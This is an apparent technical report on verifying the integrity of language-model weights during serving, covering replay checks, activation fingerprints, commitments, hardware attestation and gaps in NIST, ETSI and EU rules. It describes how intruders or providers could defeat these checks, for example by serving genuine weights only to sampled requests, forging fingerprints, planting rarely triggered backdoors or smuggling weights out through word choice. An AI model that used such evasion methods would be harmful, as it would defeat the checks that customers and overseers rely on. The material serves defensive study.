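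| Circuit in the chip, as in SILK | Works | Works if the intruder can't get the keys | Depends on who holds the keys and embeds the checks |

An operator worried about Rowhammer or faulty memory needs only an ordinary program to check the weights, because it has no reason to deceive itself. It can start with GPU hashing on hardware it already owns. It should keep the reference digests on another machine, because an attack that starts with a bit flip can end with control of the server. Li and colleagues make similar assumptions for RADAR, which is secure only if the attacker can't change the operating system kernel or the on-chip memory that stores the reference values.

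A customer who doesn't trust the operator needs the checker to run inside a TEE. The processor can measure the checker's code at start-up, just as it measures the code that enforces Modelwrap's root, and the customer can confirm that it is the approved version. This adds limited protection against the operator, who can alter both the weights and the checker after breaking the TEE with an attack like DDRop. While the TEE is intact, the operator can't reach the weights, so the check is mainly useful for finding bit flips, bugs in the serving software and changes made through a legitimate update mechanism.

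Whether a circuit like SILK's protects customers depends on who prepares the weights. Qi and colleagues assume that trusted software embeds the checks, and they exclude authorised but malicious models. A serving company that controlled this software could embed valid checks in a cheaper model, and the chip would accept it. To protect customers from the company, the publisher or an independent party would have to hold the circuit's keys.

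Even a checker that reports its results truthfully can't rule out the substitution Cai and colleagues describe, in which the provider keeps the approved weights intact but sends some requests to a cheaper model.

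## Detecting altered weights from a model's outputs

A replay check recomputes a sample of the server's answers with trusted weights. It can reveal that the server is answering with a cheaper model, even if the approved copy in memory is intact. The check can't require identical text, because the approved weights don't always produce the same text from the same prompt.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

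A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software then either takes the token with the highest logit, which is called temperature zero, or picks one at random, favouring those with high logits.

Computing a logit means adding thousands of rounded numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In half precision, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding another 1 gives 2,048, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. The order in which a GPU adds depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other requests it is processing.

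These differences usually don't affect the output. But when two tokens have nearly equal logits, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs across 1,000 runs of the same input at temperature zero.

Special software can make a model's outputs exactly repeatable on one kind of hardware, and a verifier with the same setup could then require an exact match. Providers with mixed GPUs and their own serving software can't guarantee exact repeatability, so verifiers have to judge whether a difference is small enough to be rounding error.

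### How DiFR scores an answer

DiFR, published in November 2025, first removes the differences caused by deliberate randomness. To pick a token at random, vLLM and most other modern serving programs add random noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. A starting number, called the seed, determines all of the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same noise. More than 98% of the verifier's tokens then match the server's exactly.

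The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the trusted model in a single pass, which produces the logits for every position at once. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text again. It also keeps an early difference from spoiling later comparisons, because the trusted model predicts each token from the provider's preceding tokens.

At each position, the verifier adds the shared noise to its logits and finds the token it would have picked. The score is the gap between that token's total and the total of the token the provider reported. In this invented example, the verifier would have picked "lake":

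| Candidate | Verifier's logit | Shared noise | Total | Score if the provider reported it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| lake | 5.5 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0 |
| river | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| road | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

A score of 0.7 would be unusual for an honest server. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B with matching hardware, only about one token in 1,000 from the approved setup scored above 0.12. After quantisation to 4 bits, one in 100 scored above 1.04. The serving software picks only from the most likely tokens, and a token outside the verifier's own list of these gets the maximum score. That happened for 0.04% of tokens from the approved setup and 0.92% from the 4-bit version.

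A single token's score is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the approved model on trusted hardware and records how high the averages go. If the provider may use several types of GPU, the verifier has to calibrate on all of them. This widens the range of acceptable results, so small changes become harder to detect.

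### How many tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion weights. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the altered server scores higher than one from an approved server. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The "strict" columns include only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The 8-bit cache is a smaller change: the server stores some intermediate results at lower precision but doesn't alter the weights.

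| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's main claim, an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, is correct, but it makes the test look better than it would be in practice. Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high for constant monitoring, since a company that checked 1,000 batches a day from unaltered weights would get about ten false alarms. Batches of 1,000 tokens or more would work better, and they are still only a few answers long.

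The check needs this many tokens because a slightly altered model usually produces the same tokens as the original. With minor changes to the setup, more than 95% of tokens often matched exactly, and a matching token scores zero regardless of which weights produced it.

A high score also doesn't prove that anyone changed the weights. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at the AI company Anthropic that kept its serving software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went undetected for weeks. A replay could have exposed it, but a digest of the weights would not have, because the fault was in the software that picks tokens.

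The paper also cites Moonshot AI's comparison of companies serving its Kimi K2 model. Some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference implementation in how the model called outside tools. The comparison used coarse statistics and can't distinguish altered weights from software faults, but it shows that services offered under the same model name can behave quite differently.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a small audit of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, so no shared seed was needed, and scored about 500,000 tokens per company. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model. Silicon Flow's looked like those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format that probably explains much of the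 difference.

Any customer of an open-weight model can repeat this audit today. A dishonest provider could defeat it by using the genuine weights only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the customer needs to set the seed and know exactly how the provider's software turns it into sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a common method for this. They did not test speculative decoding, a popular technique that speeds up generation with a second, smaller model and would require changes to the check.

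### Estimating how much variation is valid

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) applies the same kind of replay to a different threat, in which an intruder who controls a server smuggles the weights out by hiding them in the model's choice of words. To limit this, a verifier needs to know how likely an uncompromised server with a given seed was to produce each token. Running every request many times to measure that probability would take too much compute, so Rinberg and colleagues estimate it by treating rounding error as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution.

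Some serving software picks tokens by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and giving each token a stretch of that range as wide as its probability. Suppose "river" covers 0 to 0.60, "lake" covers 0.60 to 0.95, and the seed produces 0.62. The exact choice is "lake", but a small rounding error could move the boundary past 0.62. If the rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimated probability is about 98% for "lake", about 2% for "river", and practically zero for a token whose stretch starts at 0.95. For software that adds noise to logits, the estimate is the chance that rounding raised the reported token's score above that of the verifier's choice.

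In the experiments, rounding could have changed the choice of only about 2% of tokens. But the estimates aren't perfectly calibrated. With the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the most suspicious score possible. An answer of 300 correctly chosen tokens would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one of these, so an alarm triggered by any such token would go off falsely too often to be useful. Also checking whether the token was among those with the highest logits reduced false alarms for the same level of protection.

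Rinberg and colleagues also say the company must prevent the server from altering the log of requests, answers and seeds, run the replay on a separate machine, and keep anyone outside that machine from predicting which answers it will replay. An attacker who knew the selection could use the approved weights for those answers and altered weights for the rest.

### Comparing activations instead of words

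Much of the evidence is lost when a model turns thousands of internal numbers, called activations, into one token. Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compares the activations instead. A model typically has at least 4,096 of them per token at a given layer. The provider multiplies them by a random matrix, which both sides generate from a shared seed, to condense them into a fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. Random projections like this roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations remains large in the fingerprints.

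The comparison works even when both sides choose the same token. On the Qwen model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and with four tokens detection was perfect even by the strict measure. The method doesn't need a shared seed for choosing tokens, but the provider has to modify its serving software and send the fingerprints, which can average less than one byte per token.

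Fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run the genuine model over it, and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as the provider hoped to save. But by their own figures, processing finished text is often three to five times as efficient as generating it, so some saving could remain. The cost also wouldn't matter to an intruder who wants to plant a backdoor. For critical applications, the paper recommends using fingerprints together with scores for individual tokens, which would expose text from another model.

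### TensorCommitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Replaying an answer requires a GPU, or several for a large model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that a customer could run without a GPU. The provider commits to the activations of every layer before it knows which ones the customer will examine.

A commitment, like a digest, is a short value that fixes a larger set of data. A polynomial commitment also allows a short proof of any single entry. For example, if the entries at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, the polynomial 2x + 1 passes through all three. Subtracting the correct entry at position 2, which is 5, leaves 2x − 4, which is divisible by x − 2, while subtracting a false value of 6 leaves 2x − 5, which is not. The provider commits to the polynomial's value at a secret point and proves an entry by showing that the division works there.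 TensorCommitments arranges activations in a multidimensional grid and uses polynomials with several variables, because these are much faster to compute. Going from one variable to two cut the time for 4,096 values from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

The provider sends a 48-byte commitment with its answer. The customer's software then picks some layers at random and requests entries from them. It checks each entry's proof, recomputes the entry from the previous layer's activations and its own copy of the weights, and allows for small rounding differences.

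A 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model took about 10.2 seconds to generate a 512-token answer on an A100 GPU. The commitment and proofs added 99 milliseconds, and checking them took 12 milliseconds. Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the detection results, had similar overhead and a detection rate of 95.8%. The paper also gives timings for Mixtral, which has 47 billion weights, but no detection rate.

The attacks included random noise added to weights, altered prompts, and three ways for a provider to cut costs. The check detected 90% of the cases in which the provider secretly computed some layers at 4 bits, 92% of those in which it simplified the weight matrices, and 99% of those in which it skipped layers. TOPLOC, an earlier method that fingerprints only the last layer, detected 62%, 73%, and 97%. The paper's comparison table warrants caution because it lists a 0% detection rate for comparing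 full last-layer activations, a method the text describes as a high-accuracy upper bound.

TensorCommitments can miss small edits because recomputing a layer reveals only faults that occur in that layer. Later layers pass the check because they apply the correct weights to the altered inputs they receive. Suppose an edit noticeably changes 1% of one layer's activations and the customer checks 100 entries in each chosen layer. If the customer chooses the edited layer, the chance of finding the edit is 63%. If the customer chooses that layer only half the time, the chance falls to 32% per answer.

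Baser and colleagues prioritize checking the layers where changes tend to affect the output most. When the customer always checked the same layers, a provider who knew this could change any of the others without being caught, though only 4% of those changes altered the output. When the layers were chosen uniformly at random, the provider escaped detection 20% of the time and changed the output in about 11% of all attempts. The scheme also depends on a one-time setup in which somebody generates the secret point and then destroys it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

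The paper says that its check doesn't prove the whole computation. A zero-knowledge proof can do so without revealing the weights. The provider commits to the weights once, then proves that those weights produce a given output from a given prompt. Generating these proofs is slow. For zkLLM, a 2024 system, Baser and colleagues list a proving time of 803 seconds on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model and a verification time of less than four seconds. Karvonen and colleagues treat the 803 seconds as the time for a single token, which would make a 2,000-token answer take about 18 days to prove. They also cite ZKTorch, a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model. At these speeds, a company could prove an occasional token in a dispute but couldn't prove its normal traffic.

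### Tests for customers without the weights

A customer without a copy of the weights can compare a service's answers with those from a trusted source. Model Equality Testing, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, collects answers to the same prompts from both and measures how much the two sets differ as a whole. It does not require logits or seeds.

Comparing outputs works for checking a reseller against a model's official service, but it can't check the official service itself unless the customer has another trusted source to compare it with. Customers could compare today's answers with ones they saved last month, but a difference might only mean that the company had installed an approved update.

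Such tests are also less sensitive. The Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs a local copy of the model, typically generates 100 reference answers for each prompt, yet it couldn't reliably tell 8-bit weights from the originals. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, as Cai and colleagues suggest. If a tenth of requests go to the cheaper model, the average difference from the original's outputs shrinks to a tenth, and the customer needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

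### A change that responds to a rare trigger

A backdoor may change almost none of a model's answers, unlike quantisation, which changes every answer a little. Suppose an attacker has edited the weights so that one request in a million triggers the altered behaviour, and the company replays a random 0.1% of its traffic. On average, the company replays one triggered request per billion requests, by which time the server has answered about 1,000 triggered requests. At ten million requests a day, that takes 100 days. There is a 5% chance that none of the first 3,000 triggered requests is replayed. Replaying 1% of traffic would reduce the average from 1,000 triggered answers to 100, but would take ten times as much computation.

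Even replaying the right request may not reveal the change. The trusted model continues from the provider's text, so if the altered model begins a harmful answer that the original would have refused, only the first few tokens may look wrong, because the original might well have continued the same way after them. Averaging over thousands of tokens from other requests would hide those few. In one DiFR experiment, a simulated bug affected 1% of tokens, and averaging failed to detect it on the Qwen model. A statistic that counted only the most extreme scores detected it with 10,000 tokens. For a much rarer trigger, the company would have to score each answer separately and accept more false alarms.

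Comparing activations could find the edit sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for the trigger. The edited weights may slightly change the activations on ordinary requests even when the words stay the same. How soon this becomes visible depends on the size of the change relative to normal rounding noise. If the average distance between fingerprints shifts by a fraction s of the noise's standard deviation, a test with a 1% false alarm rate needs about 16/s² tokens for a 95% chance of detection. With 300 tokens per answer and 0.1% of traffic replayed:

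| Shift, as a fraction of the noise | Tokens to compare | Requests served by then | Triggered requests by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 5,300 | Probably none |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 530,000 | About 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 million | 53 million | About 53 |

The verifier would detect even a shift one-thousandth the size of the noise well before the 1,000 triggered answers of the simple replay. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the noise is independent from token to token and that the verifier knows the honest average exactly. In practice, different GPUs can produce small but consistent differences, and a shift smaller than those would stay hidden however many tokens the verifier compared.

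If a changed weight is only ever multiplied by zero on ordinary requests, the activations stay the same until a request contains the backdoor's trigger. A digest of the weights in memory would change even if the edit didn't affect the current request. An intruder who controls the server could also hide an edit by computing the fingerprints with the original weights. The DiFR experiments changed numerical precision and how the software chose tokens, not a few selected weights, so they don't show how large a shift a real backdoor would cause.

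### What each check requires

| Method | What the provider has to do | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Use a known way of choosing tokens and share the seeds | The weights and enough GPU memory to run them |
| Activation-DiFR | Compute and send fingerprints | The weights and enough GPU memory to run them |
| TensorCommitments | Commit to activations and answer challenges | The weights, but no GPU |
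| Zero-knowledge proof | Spend minutes or more on each token | A trusted commitment to the approved weights |
| Model Equality Testing | Nothing | Many answers from the service and from a trusted source |

Anyone can use the first three methods if the model's weights are public. If the weights are secret, only the company that owns them, or someone it trusts with a copy, can use them. A zero-knowledge proof would let outsiders check a model without seeing its weights, but someone would still have to vouch that the proof's cryptographic commitment matched the approved weights.

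A company with a closed model can run the replay itself, as Rinberg and colleagues propose. That helps it find intruders and faults, but customers have to trust what it reports. The company could give an independent auditor access to the weights inside its own data centre. The auditor would need to choose the sample and confirm that the logged answers are the ones customers received. Confirming this would be easier if the server signed each answer.

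## Why no standard for serving has been adopted

Operators who hash the weights in GPU memory, or let an auditor replay a model's answers, usually do so voluntarily. Several standards and laws address the integrity of AI models, and one European standard requires developers to publish hashes of their models. But none of the documents in the table below explicitly requires an operator to re-check weights in memory while serving a model. The closest is a US federal control that lets each organisation decide what to check and how often.

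### What existing standards and laws require

The US control, SI-7, is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies select controls from it for their systems. SI-7 requires an organisation to use "integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes", as quoted in Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*. The organisation itself specifies which software, firmware and information to check.

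An extension, SI-7(1), covers when to run integrity checks on systems of moderate or high impact. The organisation can choose to run them at startup, after certain events, at a set frequency, or any combination of these. The events include installing new software and discovering new threats, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Integrity Checks*.

An operator could fill in these blanks to create a run-time check by listing the weights in GPU memory as the information, setting the frequency to once a minute, and using another extension, SI-7(5), to restart the server whenever a check fails. A second operator that listed only its operating system and checked it at startup would also have followed the control.

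FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, fills in one of the blanks by setting the frequency of checks at "at least monthly" for its high-impact level, according to Cloudaware's *SI-7(1) Integrity Checks (M)(H)*. If someone altered a server's weights at a random moment, a monthly check would come about 15 days later on average. A server that handles ten million requests a day would have answered 150 million by then. The check would cover the weights only if the operator had put them on its list.

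SI-7(12) requires an organisation to verify chosen software before running it. NIST revised this extension in August 2025, but it still refers only to software. Weights are data that software reads, so an operator could reasonably conclude that SI-7(12) doesn't cover them.

NIST is also writing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026 the project's page still listed no public draft. That day it announced a change of name, because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

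The outline that NIST (2026) issued in January gives full text for eleven controls. SI-7 and SI-7(5) appear only in a list of candidates, with no explanation of how to apply them to a model. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, and leaves generative AI to a later volume. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlays will be optional, and organisations may adopt "as many – or as few" of their suggestions as they like.

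A separate draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), comes closer to addressing weight changes during serving in its entry on protecting data in use. The entry cites SI-7 and has the highest priority for organisations securing their AI systems, but its specific advice is about sensitive information that a model might reveal to users.

European standards are more explicit about model files. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) states that developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

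ETSI does not explicitly require whoever receives the model to compare those hashes before loading it. A broader provision requires developers and operators to have processes and tools to authenticate their assets, which an operator could satisfy with a load-time check. Once the model is running, ETSI says only that developers and operators should monitor its "internal states" where this would help with security. The hash requirement may not apply to a closed model, since a company that offers its model only through an API releases no components.

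National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223. Adoption makes it a national standard, but companies must follow it only if a law or contract requires it. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI based the standard on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The UK code is also voluntary.

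The EU AI Act is binding, but it sets goals and does not prescribe methods. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A regulator might regard weight checks as part of either duty, but neither article mentions them.

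Open Security Architecture matches SI-7 with both articles and with two clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. These matches show that the subjects overlap, but not that the articles or clauses require anyone to hash weights. NIST warns users of its own comparison tables not to "assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables".

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has the plainest wording, but RAND is a research organisation with no power to impose it. One control is to regularly "verify and validate the integrity of model weights", and another recommends hashes, checksums and signatures for the purpose. RAND doesn't specify how often to check or which copy to check, so an operator could follow the advice by rehashing the files on disk once a year.

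| Document | Status | Binding? | Load-time check | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, control SI-7 | In force, with related updates in August 2025 | For US federal systems that select it | If the organisation lists the weights | If the organisation lists the copy in memory and sets a frequency |
| NIST, AI overlays | No public draft listed on 20 October 2026 | No | SI-7 proposed, no text yet | SI-7 proposed, no text yet |
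| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | No | Cites SI-7 for stored data | Cites SI-7 for data in use |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Only through a law or contract | Hashes required from developers, general duty to authenticate assets | Monitoring recommended, no weight check named |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15(5) and 55(1)(d) | Law adopted in 2024, with duties phased in | Yes, for the systems and models covered | No method named | No method named |
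| RAND, deployment controls | Research guidance | No | Hashes, checksums and signatures | "Regularly", with no interval or location |

### More attention to theft than to alteration

One explanation for the missing standard is that people who protect weights worry mainly about theft. RAND lists 19 controls for weights at deployment and the threats each one addresses. Sixteen address model theft, and only four address model poisoning, the listed threat closest to weight tampering. The main page on deployment presents six of the 19 controls, all of which address theft. The two integrity checks appear only in an appendix.

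ETSI's standard has a similar emphasis. It mentions model weights in only one provision, which requires developers to protect weights that could be confidential. NIST's January outline has a full entry on preventing exfiltration, the removal of information from a system, but the text for SI-7 has not yet been written. The outline is weaker evidence, because NIST chose its eleven controls to illustrate a format and said the list was incomplete.

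The focus on theft is only part of the explanation, because some efforts do address alteration. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported that NIST's concept paper for the overlays put "model integrity" first among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. ETSI's hashes and the OpenSSF signing format are also meant to reveal alteration. But these efforts all treat alteration as something that happens before a model reaches the server. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures "each time the model is used", but its examples are uploading a model to a hub, choosing it for an application and using it to build another model, all of which happen before the weights are in GPU memory.

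Some defences against theft also prevent tampering. Restricting access to a server, for example, reduces the number of people who could copy or change the weights. Other defences, such as limits on outgoing traffic, protect only against theft. A thief has to move 140 GB out of the data centre to steal Llama 3 70B, and a traffic limit can make that slow and conspicuous. An attacker who wants to damage a model may not need to move any data out, as GPUHammer showed by ruining image classifiers with one flipped bit. An organisation that judged its weights secure because nobody could copy them might be unable to detect a change to them.

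### Few known attacks on served weights

Attacks that alter model weights have few known victims, so a standards body could reasonably put prompt injection or stolen credentials ahead of them. Semgrep found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, and Hugging Face reported no tampering with public models after the July break-in.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, because most victims could not recognise one. Semgrep points out that a company can audit a hosted model's prompts and responses but cannot see whether someone has changed the weights through fine-tuning. Operators who don't compare the weights with a reference will probably record any fault caused by a change as a software bug or a bad answer.

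Zhang and colleagues' audit of unofficial resellers provides some evidence that sellers substitute models. The argument from a lack of incidents is therefore stronger for intruders editing weights in memory than for providers swapping models.

### Layouts, costs and hardware makers

The layout of model weights in memory varies with the serving software, so it is hard to write a rule around a single published digest. But operators can compute their own reference digests from signed files, so a rule could require them to check the weights in memory without specifying the digest values. Varying layouts also don't explain why operators have no explicit duty to verify files before loading them, since the files still match the publisher's digests at that point.

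Verifying the weights when they are loaded slows a server only at startup, and hashing GPU memory once a minute would probably take little of the GPUs' time. But checking every block of memory as the processor reads it would require new chips.

Overhead is a good reason not to require checks on every read yet, but it does not justify rejecting periodic checks. The main difficulty with periodic checks is the lack of measurements on busy servers, which would leave a committee with little evidence for deciding how often to run them.

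Hardware makers are a bigger obstacle for customers who want proof. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA control the keys behind their attestations and decide which attacks to defend against. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks such as DDRop. A standards body could define a common format for reports about weights, but current GPUs still could not attest to a digest of their own memory.

The IETF nevertheless agreed in RFC 9334 on attestation roles that apply across manufacturers, and Tinfoil built Modelwrap from a standard Linux feature and existing processor attestation. Operators don't need attestation to check their own machines. The hardware makers' control therefore helps explain why customers can't get proof of what is in GPU memory, but not why operators have no specific duty to check it.

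### Weak incentives and divided responsibility

Providers have little to gain from letting customers verify weights. A provider that publishes digests of its weights can no longer save money by quietly serving a quantised model. Digests would also reveal every update to customers, including ones the company would prefer not to discuss. An honest provider might hope to charge more for verified weights, but a dishonest competitor can claim to offer them too, and few customers can tell which claim is true without a common test.

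Some companies do offer evidence of what their servers run. Tinfoil has made verification part of its product, and Apple logs the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers. Both sell privacy to customers who already have a reason to ask what a server is running. Silicon Flow was also open about precision, advertising its version of Llama 3.1 8B as 8-bit. Verification can therefore suit a provider's business, but these cases aren't evidence that most customers will pay for it.

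Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use NIST's profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care, even though it is optional. Because of that legal risk, a clear statement about weights in the profile could have more effect than its optional status suggests. As the profile stands, a provider could follow the specific advice in the entry on data in use by filtering outputs and restricting access, without ever hashing the model.

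Responsibility is also divided among several companies. Suppose Meta publishes a model, a hosting company serves it on machines rented from a cloud provider, and a bank uses the service for a customer assistant. Under ETSI's definitions, Meta is a developer and has to release hashes. The hosting company and the bank would probably both be "system operators", which have to authenticate their assets.

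Nobody has an explicit duty to give the bank evidence about the weights used to answer its requests. The bank never receives the weights, so it has nothing to compare with Meta's hashes. The hosting company does receive them, but it could meet its duty by checking the files once, when it downloads them. The cloud provider controls the hypervisor and could alter the files afterward. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud providers support compliance. It also requires operators to tell users before updating a model, which helps with announced changes.

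Divided responsibility makes a standard for serving harder to write, but it can't be the main reason that none exists. Many AI companies train a model and serve it themselves. Such a company, which ETSI treats as both developer and system operator, has the signed weights, the serving software and the server settings, so it could run a full check without anyone else's cooperation. ETSI's standard still doesn't require one.

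Incentives explain more than layouts and divided responsibility do, because they matter even at a company that controls its whole system, where the other two are much smaller problems. The operator would pay for the check, while much of the benefit would go to customers who can't see whether it was done. Those customers apply little pressure because few attacks are known. The emphasis on theft fits the same pattern, since a company whose weights are stolen bears the loss itself.

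### Whether a new standard is needed now

One argument against a new standard is that existing controls are enough. According to NIST's draft profile, the measures for protecting stored AI data from corruption are the same as for other software. The SI-7 control already lets an operator require checks on its weights as often as it wants. A separate standard could add paperwork without adding a capability, and its costs would fall most heavily on small hosting companies.

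Together, access control, signing and confidential computing also cover much of the risk. If all three work, and dm-verity checks the files as the server reads them, a run-time check should find only hardware faults, software bugs and unrecorded updates, which operators have their own reasons to look for.

Standardising too early is also a risk. A standard based on one of the attested TLS methods that failed in Sardar's tests would have given customers false confidence, and every company that adopted it would have had to replace equipment or software. Methods for hashing weights on GPUs are even less mature, and most of the evidence for them comes from research prototypes.

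The counterargument is that each of these protections fails to stop someone who could change the weights. Access control doesn't stop the serving company or a Rowhammer attacker, signatures don't cover the copy in memory, and attacks such as DDRop can defeat confidential computing. An operator could adopt all three and still have no way to detect that one had failed.

Existing controls also leave customers unable to compare providers. Two hosting companies could both truthfully say they follow SI-7, even if one hashes GPU memory every minute and the other checks its operating system every month. More broadly, *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) acknowledges that AI security guidelines are "often very high-level". Semgrep wants provenance standards and independent auditors for models, arguing that buyers of other software don't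 rely on the vendor to certify its own security. But auditors could do little with SI-7, because it lets the vendor choose what to measure.

Opponents of a new standard have the better argument where operators are protecting their own servers. Operators can fill in SI-7's blanks today, and NIST could make that normal practice by naming the copy of the weights in memory in its overlay for generative AI. But the results of an SI-7 check stay with the operator, so customers have a good case for a standard on load-time evidence. It could be adopted now because Modelwrap already produces that evidence, although attacks on TEEs limit how far customers should trust it. A standard that required proof of what is in GPU memory would be premature, because until GPUs can attest to a digest of their own memory, most providers could offer customers only their word.

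## What a standard would need to specify

A useful standard must be precise enough that customers could use the same program to check evidence from any two companies that follow it. Several people have begun drafting parts of one as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is the broadest of these, and describes a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to each of its answers.

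Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, so an individual draft like this one has no endorsement from the IETF. Sharif labelled it as intended for the standards track, but it expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a successor.

### From signed weights to signed answers

Each record in Sharif's chain contains the digest of the record before it, so a customer can start from an answer and work backward. After an opening record about the training data, the chain has four links:

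1. The developer signs a digest of the weights. For a large model, this is the root of a Merkle tree with one digest per layer.
2. Anyone who quantises the model signs a quantisation record. It gives the digests before and after, the tool they used, and how much the weights in each layer changed.
3. The provider signs a deployment record. It links the digest of the deployed weights to a new signing key and includes a hardware attestation.
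4. The server uses that key to sign each answer, together with the digest of the request, the time and the digest of the weights.

Sharif recommends rejecting a quantised model if its rounding errors exceed a set limit, because unusually large errors may indicate tampering. But a careful attacker could keep the errors close to the normal range. Suppose the quantised weights have to be multiples of 0.01. An honest tool rounds 0.0149 down to 0.01, an error of 0.0049. An attacker who rounds it up to 0.02 makes an error of 0.0051, so a limit set slightly above the honest maximum of 0.005 would allow it. A stronger check is to run the same tool on the signed original and compare the digests. The record makes this possible because it includes a digest of the tool, but the tool has to give the same result every time.

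### What a signed answer proves

A signed answer lets the customer detect changes made in transit and gives them lasting evidence of what the provider claimed. But Sharif's signing procedure doesn't measure the weights in use. The server just includes the digest it has on record.

A dishonest company could load the approved 140 GB model, create a valid deployment record, and then switch to the 35 GB four-bit version. If it kept signing answers with the approved digest, the customer would find a valid signature, a recent timestamp and the expected digest. Following the chain of records back to the training data wouldn't reveal the switch, because all the earlier records are genuine.

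The hardware attestation in the deployment record could make this harder, but Sharif's verification steps don't include checking it. Comparing the digest in an answer with a list of approved models is optional.

Two later individual drafts state this limit more openly. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) adapts the methods mail servers use to detect forged senders. Providers sign their answers and can declare publicly that they sign all of them, which makes a missing signature suspicious. Flores acknowledges that "a seal is not evidence that the named model actually performed the computation", but if the provider lies, the customer has a signed record of the false claim.

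*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a program inside a TEE that signs a receipt for each answer. The program creates its signing key inside the TEE, and the hardware's attestation covers the key, so the operator can't sign receipts from an ordinary machine while the TEE is secure. The receipt also includes a digest of the model, but Tsyrulnikov warns that the digest alone doesn't prove that the server loaded or ran that model.

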